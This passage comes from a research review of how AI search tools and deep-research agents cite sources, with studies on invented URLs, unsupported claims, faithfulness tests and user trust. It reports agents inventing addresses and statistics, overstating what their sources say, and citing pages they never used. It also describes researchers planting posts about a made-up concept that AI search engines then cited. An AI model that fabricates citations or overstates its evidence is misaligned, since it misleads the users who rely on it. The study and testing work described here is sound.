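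The reported average drop of about 42% is the mean of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Opus 4.6, both in percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its score and Opus 4.6 lost 28%. The two models also declined in very different ways. Over half of GPT-5.4's drop came between two and ten calls, and most of the rest between 100 and 150, while Opus 4.6 declined slowly and hardly changed after 50. These call counts are limits, so a model allowed 150 calls may have made fewer.

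The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each score, but the percentages show how small the samples could be. At ten calls, 92.3% of Opus 4.6's links worked and 74.4% of its facts matched. The smallest sample that produces both figures is 39 citations, with 36 working links and 29 matching facts. Likewise, the smallest possible samples are 49 citations at 50 calls and 47 at 70. The real samples could be multiples of these, but a single long report can easily contain 39 to 49 citations. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6% could come from just 11 of 14 citations, which would give a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 95%.

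Small samples are a particular problem here because research agents choose different sources each time. Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day in April 2026. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of web addresses that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The median was just over 0.01, so two reports with 79 addresses each typically shared only one or two. The median was higher, at 0.12, for the names of companies, hacker groups and other entities. The study covered only one prompt and didn't test whether the cited pages supported the reports' claims, and different addresses can contain the same evidence. Still, a score based on one or two reports could be quite different in another run, which would cite almost entirely different pages.

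The scores could also fall without any increase in misread sources. A model that has searched more may write more sentences per link, in which case the parser will test more sentences against pages that were never meant to support them. More searching probably did lower the score in this setup, given the steady decline in Opus 4.6 and the large one in GPT-5.4. But the 62-point fall is a poor guide to how much another agent's score would change.

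### Addresses that never existed

A link can also fail because the model made up the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 addresses that ten systems cited on DeepResearch Bench tasks. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of addresses were invented, and 5% to 18% didn't open, counting both invented addresses and real pages that had since disappeared.

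For the two research agents together, 10.7% of addresses were invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses and had by far the highest rate:

| Company | Invented, search models | Invented, research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.6–4.8% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.4–8.8% | 3.5% |

Google's agent invented more addresses than Google's search models did, while OpenAI's agent invented fewer than OpenAI's search models. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to addresses it has visited, but they couldn't check this. They call their rates of invented addresses lower bounds. That seems too confident, because a real page that went offline would count as invented if the archive had never saved it.

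Dead links may explain many of the unsupported citations that Du and colleagues found for Google's agent. They judged 19% of its citations unsupported, and 18.5% of its links didn't open when Rao and colleagues tried them. The match could be partly a coincidence, since some pages may have disappeared between the two tests. For OpenAI's agent, 22% of citations were unsupported but only 10% of links didn't open, so at least half of its unsupported citations probably have another cause.

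Invented web addresses are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three search models a small program that tests links and let them replace the bad ones. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it or returned ambiguous responses. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

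Models have also become fairly good at recalling real sources without any search. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 research papers. The study matched 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model used little reasoning and 84.8% when it used a lot.

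A program that tests links can't detect when a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on open biomedical questions, an LLM judge found that 13.0% of citations to publications and 20.3% of citations to registered clinical trials didn't support the claim. Of all the citations the judge could assess, 28.1% supported the claim only partially.

### Which step introduces the error?

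Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in three open-source research agents back to the step that made them. For each sentence, an LLM judge looked only at the text that one agent had received and the text it produced. There are four kinds of error:

- Hallucination: the input doesn't support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only in a part that has no citation.
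- Uncited output: the input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- Insufficient citations: the agent passed on some of the necessary citations but not all.

In AI-Q, agents made many more errors when they combined several documents than when they worked from one. Only 3.8% of the snippets that searchers copied from a page lacked necessary context. When searchers summarized all the pages from a query, 62% of sentences contained an error. The rate was 71% for researchers and 31% for the orchestrator.

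Across 20 tasks, citation recall in the final reports was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator often invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored close to MS-Agent's for overall quality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also warns that a report can get a high quality score even when readers can't verify its citations.

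Hirsch and colleagues attribute 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although it makes fewer errors than the researchers. This is partly because their tracing method works backwards from the final report and stops at the first error. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The judge also matched the final human label for only 76% of 50 sentences.

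About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations and 30% were hallucinations, so Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes. In one, they gave the orchestrator snippets from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, they instructed it in the prompt not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% without lowering report quality. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be partly due to chance.

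### Reports by newer models

For models released since mid-2026, studies measure related qualities instead of the share of claims that are supported. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rated reports from nine research agents on 40 tasks. Its evidence score covers both the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims. ChatGPT's agent with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude's with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini's with 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores are not percentages of supported claims, and the evaluation checked only selected claims against their sources. When people compared 80 pairs of reports, the evaluation matched their choice of the report with better evidence only 59% of the time, the lowest agreement of the five qualities tested.

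Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for "smoothing", which means drawing conclusions stronger than the cited pages support. One report claimed that a way for institutions to train a model together without sharing their data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their datasets while strictly preserving privacy. According to the cited sources, the method only reduces the dataset problem and the privacy risk. A checker that looks for a supporting passage might accept such a claim because the sources support part of it.

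Their program extracts a report's main conclusions, searches all the cited pages for evidence for and against each one, and rates each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or higher. The range was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini's research agent. These shares are rough, since one human annotator agreed with only 62% of the program's scores of 3 or higher.

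One likely cause is that the models rarely open the pages they cite. On one set of 65 questions, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and otherwise relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, although it may have seen more of the text in its search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the pages they had cited, instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or both. This is the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher:

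| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full pages | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

More text from the same sources therefore helped, especially when the models also had instructions for using it. This is consistent with the falling scores in Onweller and colleagues' test if extra searches mostly add snippets. An agent can collect many more facts to write about from 150 searches without seeing the paragraphs that qualify them.

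## Is an answer with supporting citations more likely to be true?

In principle, an answer with supporting citations is more likely to be true, because web pages are right more often than they are wrong. But researchers have so far found only a weak link between support and accuracy, or none. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit of health questions, AI Overviews with better support scored no higher against physicians' criteria. In Oumi's audit of short factual questions, a supported claim was only slight evidence that the overview had the right answer.

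### Why support should count as evidence

How much support should raise confidence in a claim depends on how often false claims have support too. In terms of odds (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false), the rule is:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{support})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{support})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{support} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{support} \mid \text{false})}$$

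The likelihood ratio is the share of true claims that cited pages support divided by the share of false claims they support. If cited pages support 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the ratio is 4. Finding support for a claim that had a 50% chance of being true then raises that chance to 80%. If the pages support 60% of false claims instead of 20%, the chance rises only to 57%.

A citation can support a false claim because the cited page is wrong, such as a page that gives Bonn as Germany's capital. This can also happen when the model writes a claim from memory and the system then looks for a page that supports it. For popular errors, such a search may succeed almost as often as it does for true claims.

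An answer can also mislead even when all its claims are true and supported. Suppose someone who takes blood thinners asks what helps with back pain. The answer says that ibuprofen helps and cites a page that supports this, but leaves out that taking ibuprofen with blood thinners raises the risk of bleeding. Citation recall and citation precision would both be 100%, because they only measure what an answer contains.

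### Support and accuracy in health answers

Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, which includes a list of criteria written by physicians for each question. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge which criteria each overview met. On the criteria for accuracy and completeness, the average overview earned 39% of the available points.

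The correlation between this score and the share of supported statements was 0.01 (Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1). It was also 0.01 for the accuracy criteria alone and −0.04 for completeness alone. None of the three differs significantly from zero. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

Support and score had a weak positive correlation of 0.06 for single-message questions of up to 44 words. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but support accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the ranking by score.

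Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be partly right:

- The cited pages may be out of date or differ from the medical consensus, so that repeating them faithfully doesn't help.
- Google's model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages.
- The system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

Their data can't separate these. For that, someone would have to compare the overviews with answers that the same model gives without a search.

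The scoring probably explains part of the result. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for errors. A citation checker can't detect missing content, so the correlation would be low even if every cited page were right. Comparing support with outright errors would be more informative. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 22% of these overviews made at least one such claim.

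Noise in either measure also pulls the correlation toward zero. HallOumi could score only about 3.5 statements per overview and often disagreed with people. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, although it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. If only half of the variation in each measure were real, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1. With roughly 3,000 overviews, the margin of error is about 0.04, so a correlation of 0.1 would have been easy to see. Noise could therefore hide only a weak link between support and the score.

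The comparison of cited and uncited overviews is less convincing, because the two groups answered different questions. Google left out citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions but only 6.4% of low-risk ones. Overviews for high-risk questions also scored much higher, mainly because these questions include emergencies, where an overview earns points for sending the user to a doctor. But uncited overviews were also more common for complex questions, where scores were lower than for simple ones. Only 320 of the scored overviews had no citations, so the difference of 1.2 points has a margin of error of about five points either way.

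### Support in correct and incorrect overviews

For Oumi's audit, Webb gives the number of supported claims separately for overviews with right and wrong answers. Per 100 claims, the counts are:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview has the right answer | 63 | 29 | 68% |
| Overview has the wrong answer | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Claims from overviews with the right answer are about 1.4 times as likely to be supported as claims from overviews with a wrong answer (a likelihood ratio of 0.68/0.50). One of these claims picked at random has a 92% chance of coming from an overview with the right answer. That chance rises to 94% (63 of 67) if the claim is supported and falls to 88% (29 of 33) if it isn't.

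If a grader thinks an overview is as likely to be right as wrong, finding one supported claim should raise their estimate of the chance that it is right from 50% to about 58%. Because the published counts are rounded, the share of claims in incorrect overviews that are supported could be anywhere from 44% to 56%, which would put the new estimate between 55% and 61%. Three supported claims would raise it to 72% if they were independent evidence, but supported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews, so the increase should be smaller.

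Most of these claims don't answer the question, though, and Oumi checked only whether the answer was correct. An overview can give the wrong year for Yo-Yo Ma's entry into the Classical Music Hall of Fame and still cite a page that supports its claim that he is a cellist.

Support for the claim that answers the question could be much better evidence. Suppose an overview makes three claims, one of which is the answer, and the other two are supported 68% of the time whether or not the answer is right. For average support in incorrect overviews to be 50%, wrong answers would have to be supported only 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a supported answer would then be about 5, enough to raise a grader's confidence that the answer is right from 50% to 84%. The assumption about the other two claims is optimistic, because a search that finds the wrong pages probably weakens their support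 too. Still, a grader with time to open only one link should open the one cited for the answer.

Accuracy and citation support can also change in opposite directions, as they did between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 in Oumi's comparison. A model that stores more facts can answer correctly without relying on the pages it cites.

### Do more credible sources help?

A claim supported by Reuters should be more likely to be true than one supported by an anonymous blog. Xu and colleagues rated the websites cited in AI Overviews with a score from 0 to 1 that combines ratings by experts and ordinary readers. Reuters gets 1.00, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The cited pages averaged 0.73, and first-page results for the same searches averaged 0.61. However, another rating, based on how news sites link to each other, showed no clear difference between the two groups.

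For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews cited slightly less credible pages than the top five ordinary results. The overviews drew more on commercial publishers like WebMD and Healthline and less on government health services and academic hospitals. The two studies differ in topic, and Xu and colleagues rated whole websites, while Agnoli and colleagues rated individual pages.

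Xu and colleagues' abstract calls source quality and support "largely independent", but the paper gives no correlation between the two. Its figures for individual topics suggest that they are related:

| Topic | Claims supported | Average credibility of cited pages | Credibility rank among 19 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 94.8% | 0.737 | 5–6 (tie) |
| Politics | 93.7% | 0.737 | 5–6 (tie) |
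| Science | 91.8% | 0.769 | 1 |
| Business and finance | 91.4% | 0.751 | 2 |
| Hobbies and leisure | 91.4% | 0.738 | 4 |

The five topics with the best support are all among the six with the most credible sources; the sixth is sports. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen only about once in 1,900 times, though a pattern found after the fact deserves some suspicion. The overlap also doesn't show that credible pages cause better support, because subjects like science and politics have many well-written articles, which would raise both figures. Within a single topic, overviews with credible sources might have no better support than other overviews.

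The credibility of an answer's sources also had little relation to its accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues rated the cited pages on two checklists for health websites. The first, HONcode, covers whether a page has a qualified author, reviewer or institution behind it and whether it presents itself as a supplement to a doctor's advice. HONcode scores had a correlation of 0.10 with the accuracy and completeness of the answers. The second, from the medical journal JAMA, covers named authors, references, dates, and disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest. JAMA scores had a correlation of −0.05, perhaps because consumer websites and blogs often name their authors whether or not the content is good.

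### Testing whether the model used the page

Two of the explanations for the health results depend on citation faithfulness, meaning whether the model used the pages it cites. Wallat and colleagues list two conditions a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant facts on the cited page, the model should change its claim or rely on something else. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citation should not change.

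Their experiment with pasted words tested the second condition. Such experiments need a control run, as a variant by Khan and Bhuyan shows. They pasted words into passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, and the model then cited those passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the pasted words, it cited them 100% of the time, because they had been picked for being cited, so the high rate isn't evidence that the pasted words led the model to cite them.

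Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the first condition by changing facts in the sources. The procedure is:

1. Ask a model a question, give it five Wikipedia passages, and let it write an answer with citations.
2. Find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
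4. Ask the same question again.

A model that now gives the false date relied on the passages, and one that repeats the original date relied on its memory. An answer with neither date doesn't count. Changing the titles matters because in an earlier version of the test, which left them unchanged, the models appeared to use their memory about twice as often.

Among five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. It was 15.7% for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The results also depended on how far the false date was from the real one:

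| Change to the date | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to fall back on its memory if the page puts a modern event in the 19th century. So the test measures whether the model follows the page or its memory when the two disagree. They agreed when the model gave its original answer, so it may have used either or both. A model that rejects an absurd date might well have used the page when the date was right, and one that repeats a false date might still have answered from memory the first time. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model repeated the false date but also gave the real one and added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as use of the page.

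In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't identify a claim from memory by a missing citation.

Entailment classifiers couldn't recognize claims the model made from memory either. Abbas and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the page. The classifiers did no better than guessing, which gives 0.5. The researchers argue that this failure is unavoidable because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

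That argument doesn't explain this result, though it is right about ordinary use, where the page and the model's memory usually agree. After the edit, no passage contained the original date, so a careful checker should have rejected the claims that repeated it. The classifiers missed a wrong date, a common type of error for them.

A tester can also delete a source passage instead of altering it, then measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same claim. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, this method distinguished only weakly between claims based on the passages and claims based on the model's memory, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. One likely reason is that the model can still make the claim if another passage or its memory contains the same fact.

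Comparing the model's probability for the disputed date with and without all the passages worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this mostly shows whether the model *could* have answered from memory, which is also true of many facts that are on the page. The method would also raise too many false alarms. If 8 of 100 claims come from memory, a detector that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 25% of the others would flag about 29 claims, about 23 of them wrongly.

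*How Do LLMs Cite?* instead uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal signals from one run of the model into another to see which parts change the citation. By manipulating those parts, they were able to make the model add missing citations.

All these tests require control over the text that the model receives, and usually access to its internals. Outsiders have neither for Google's AI Overviews or ChatGPT, so they can't run the tests on those products, and the rates from small open models may not apply there. Better answers don't guarantee more faithful citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents whose training had rewarded correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the model it was built from.

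### False pages

A model can accurately report what a page says and still be wrong if the page is false. In spring 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues posted on public websites about a technical concept they had made up (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). Within seven days, eight of ten AI search engines cited the posts, including all four in the study that mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity). Southern reported the result for these four on October 19 (*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, 2026).

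The engines didn't always repeat what they cited. Counting from the first answer in which an engine cited one of the posts, an average of 63% of its answers cited one, but only 32% contained details that the researchers had invented. An answer can cite a page while doubting it, so neither figure shows how many answers presented the concept as real.

The posts had much less effect on a subject that people had already written about. For a debate about technology, three of the ten engines cited them, and only 3.5% of the later answers included the planted details. But a lack of competing pages can't be the whole explanation, because only three engines cited the posts about an invented product that nobody had written about before. A follow-up with ten more invented topics supported the original result, with three to eight engines citing the posts on each of nine topics.

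These results don't measure how often AI search engines cite false pages in normal use. Liu, Hong and colleagues chose harmless subjects, mostly with little or no other coverage, and they say that results may differ for contested commercial or political topics. Support from a single page is good evidence as long as nobody has a reason to write falsehoods about the subject. For an obscure subject, however, the likelihood ratio can fall sharply, because one invented page can become the only source.

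False pages also turn up outside experiments. PPC Land's *The AI slop loop* describes how Perplexity reported a September 2025 Google search update that never happened, citing blogs from two marketing agencies. The posts were AI-generated, and other websites repeated the story. Someone who checked several of those sites would have found that they agreed, but they weren't independent evidence because they were repeating the same false story.

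Deleting a false page doesn't immediately stop AI search engines from citing it. Liu, Hong and colleagues took down their posts after 11 days, and some engines still cited them four days later. A reader who clicked such a link would have found nothing, while a checker with a saved copy of the page would still have found support for the answer.

All ten companies received the results, and six replied that they would consider them. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Enforcement is difficult because the text of a page rarely reveals why someone wrote it. Liu, Hong and colleagues suggest looking at other signs, such as near-identical posts on several websites or an account that suddenly changes its subject.

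## Do citations make answers look more credible than they are?

Citations make people trust AI answers slightly more, and members of the public seem to give about as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature, by contrast, prefer answers whose citations support the text and rate answers with bad citations lower. Language models that grade answers without reading the sources can be easy to mislead. In a 2026 test, one such model did no better than guessing when the wrong answers came with invented references.

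### Two experiments on trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the study's website cut them to three sentences. Participants saw either no citations, one per answer, or five. The website found the citations by searching Google for the finished answer and attaching the top results, so a "valid" citation in this study is a page that ranked highly for the answer's text, not a source used to write it. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the website instead attached random links from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon could cite a recipe.

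| Citations per answer | Average trust | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Citations raised trust ratings by about 0.4 points, which is about a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation. The small difference between one citation and five was not significant. Answers to factual questions scored 0.37 points higher than answers to other questions, so the kind of question mattered about as much as the citations did.

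Participants trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for that is weak. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for uncited answers, and the difference was not significant.

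Comparing all answers with random citations to uncited answers requires other figures. In Ding and colleagues' regression, having a citation adds 0.39 points and randomness subtracts 0.27, which leaves answers with random citations 0.13 points above uncited ones. The group averages suggest a larger gap. Cited answers as a whole scored 0.41 points above uncited ones. If the 87 people with random citations gave ratings 0.27 points below those of the other 110, their answers would still be 0.26 points above uncited ones. Both gaps are hard to distinguish from zero, because the margin of error is about 0.2 points if all ratings are independent, and it is larger than that because each participant gave ten.

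That dependence also makes the main result less certain. The regression treats about 3,000 ratings as separate pieces of evidence, although some people give higher ratings than others. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be about 1.9 times as large (√(1 + 9 × 0.3)). Citations probably still have an effect, but it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.74 points.

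Participants rarely looked at where the citations led. Hovering over a citation displayed its web address, and Ding and colleagues counted an answer as checked if the participant hovered over any of its citations. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or about one in ten. The researchers did not record whether anyone opened a page. Of the people who saw one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once during the experiment, compared with 58% of those who saw five, though it is also easier to hover over a citation by accident when there are five.

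People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On that view, people who doubt an answer should be more likely to check it. Checking could also cause doubt, since people might see an odd address. But people who had checked a random citation trusted the next few answers no less than before, so any such doubt didn't last.

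Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in which all participants read the same answers. They collected the nine answers from Google's AI Overviews in January 2024, on subjects such as gun control, climate change and how often adults need vaccines. Of 4,927 American adults, 785 saw the answers with clickable links, 814 saw the same text without links, and the rest saw other designs. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed.

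Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. The effect on trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, about half as large as in the smaller experiment. It is also less certain than the reported significance level of 0.001 suggests, because that calculation treats the nine ratings from each person as independent. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups, an effect this large came up about 3% of the time.

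To test whether link quality affected trust, the researchers made altered versions of seven answers, each with one bad link. The bad link was broken in five of them and opened an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the group with links saw three of the seven answers with the bad link and four with the original links. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not significant.

Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". That is a bit too strong, because they replaced only one link per answer, so participants never rated an answer whose links were all bad. For the two answers with a link to an irrelevant page, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.13 points, which is larger than the benefit of having links at all. People who opened an irrelevant page might therefore have lost all the extra trust, and this test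 could have failed to detect it.

Most participants probably never discovered the bad links. People who saw links made about one more click for every three answers than people who didn't, and they spent six seconds longer on each answer. Even if all the extra clicks went to sources, participants left most links unopened. The extra attention was greatest at the start and then faded, but even participants whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer no less than others did.

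One answer contained a serious mistake before anyone tampered with it. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's system included tax cuts and higher spending, which are remedies for *deflation*. It cited an article about how governments fight deflation, and the title alone could have alerted a reader to the mistake. Yet inflation was one of only three subjects on which links significantly raised trust, along with jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. Though it is a single answer, it is the clearest case in either experiment of a link making text more credible than it should have been.

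People without a college degree, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats responded more strongly to links than others did. How often someone used AI made no significant difference.

Li and Aral also tested colored highlights. Orange marked statements for which Google had supposedly found conflicting content or nothing relevant, and green marked statements with similar content elsewhere. The highlights lowered trust by 0.16 points, nearly twice as much as links raised it, so a visible warning in the text affected people more than links they had to open. Trust fell even when some highlights were green.

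The experiments show that people raise their ratings without looking at the evidence. Neither experiment measured whether people detected errors, because participants weren't asked whether an answer was right. Higher trust is a mistake only if the answer doesn't deserve it, and many of these answers were probably correct. A different kind of study is needed to measure how well people who do look at the evidence can find mistakes.

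### How the public votes

Votes between two answers come closer to ordinary use, because people ask what they want to know. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 such votes on a public website in spring 2025. A visitor typed a question, two anonymous AI systems with web search answered it side by side, and the visitor chose the better answer or declared a tie. The citations were clickable, but a vote doesn't show whether the voter opened any of them.

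Miroyan and colleagues analyzed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives every system a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the odds that a voter prefers one system to the other. Researchers can add other differences between the answers, such as the number of citations, and each gets a coefficient that shows how much it shifts those odds. In symbols:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

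Here *β*<sub>A</sub> and *β*<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two systems, *z* is answer A's lead on some feature, on a normalized scale, and *γ* is that feature's coefficient. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If the two systems are equally strong, a one-unit lead in citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Length had a slightly larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.334, so the same lead in length raises the chance to 58%.

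For about 780 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit lead in either gives an answer a 57% chance of winning. Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations about as much credit as supporting ones. They did not noticeably penalize contradicting citations, whose coefficient did not differ significantly from zero, though contradictions are probably too rare in a sample of this size for a precise estimate.

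Miroyan and colleagues stress that this result is correlational. Nobody added or removed citations to see whether the votes changed, and at least three things besides the citations' influence on voters could produce this pattern.

Answer length could explain part of the link between citations and votes. Longer answers make more claims, so they tend to have more citations of both kinds, and voters like longer answers anyway. The description of the analysis by citation type doesn't mention a correction for length.

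The checker's mistakes could also bring the two coefficients closer together. If Gemini often labeled supporting citations as irrelevant, the "irrelevant" group would contain many good citations, which voters had good reason to like. The judges in Leung and colleagues' test often made such mistakes. The "irrelevant" label was also crude. It was meant only for claims that had nothing to do with the cited page, but when Miroyan and colleagues read some of these cases, they found claims that went only slightly beyond the source, as well as invented connections. Voters who liked answers with claims that went slightly beyond the source weren't necessarily swayed by the mere presence of a citation.

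Finally, citations may reflect a more thorough search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro model won 63.9% of its contests when it could take in more search results, compared with 57.6% on the medium setting. It also cited more sources when it had more results. Voters may have preferred the better-informed answer and cared little about the links themselves.

Voters' preferences varied with the sites an answer cited. Answers that cited programming sites like Stack Overflow, blogs and forums, or social media did slightly better than others with the same number of citations. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles are long and general and people often wanted current news. One voter with a question about sports preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one based on Wikipedia. People could make such choices from a website's name alone, which doesn't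 show whether the page supports the claim.

### How researchers vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, set up a similar contest for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Their 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. A language model, o4-mini, judged whether the citations supported the answers. These are the coefficients from the two platforms:

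| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154, together with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

For researchers, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning to 54%, and a one-unit lead in bad citations lowered it to 46%. The total number of citations hardly mattered.

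The two studies are not perfectly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category. Researchers might have penalized the contradicting citations and overlooked the irrelevant ones. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because contradictions are usually rarer. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, for instance, missing support was more than twice as common as contradiction.

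Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked at what else about citations appeals to researchers. They took 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The value *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer with four citations to four different papers scores 2 bits. An answer with eight citations, two to each of four papers, also scores 2 bits. If five of the eight go to one paper and one goes to each of the other three papers, the score drops to about 1.5 bits.

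Researchers preferred answers with more variety but fewer citations. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to be preferred if it had one standard deviation more variety than the other answer, and 3.5 points less likely if it had one standard deviation more citations. These figures come from a regression that also accounts for length, how much each answer says that the other doesn't, and differences between models and subjects.

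This differs from the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations on the same platform because the two analyses measure different things. When variety is held constant, answers with more citations are mostly those that repeat their sources. Citing four papers a total of eight times instead of once each interrupts the text twice as often without giving readers more papers to read, which researchers may find tedious.

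The same pattern was stronger on a second dataset, ResearchQA. Variety was associated with an 11.7-point higher chance of winning, and number with a 6.5-point lower chance. An answer's chance of winning was also 10.1 points lower for each standard deviation of mismatches between its text and its reference list, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh reference. The exact sizes deserve little weight because this dataset has only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models. Both sets of results are correlations.

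### Why the public and researchers differ

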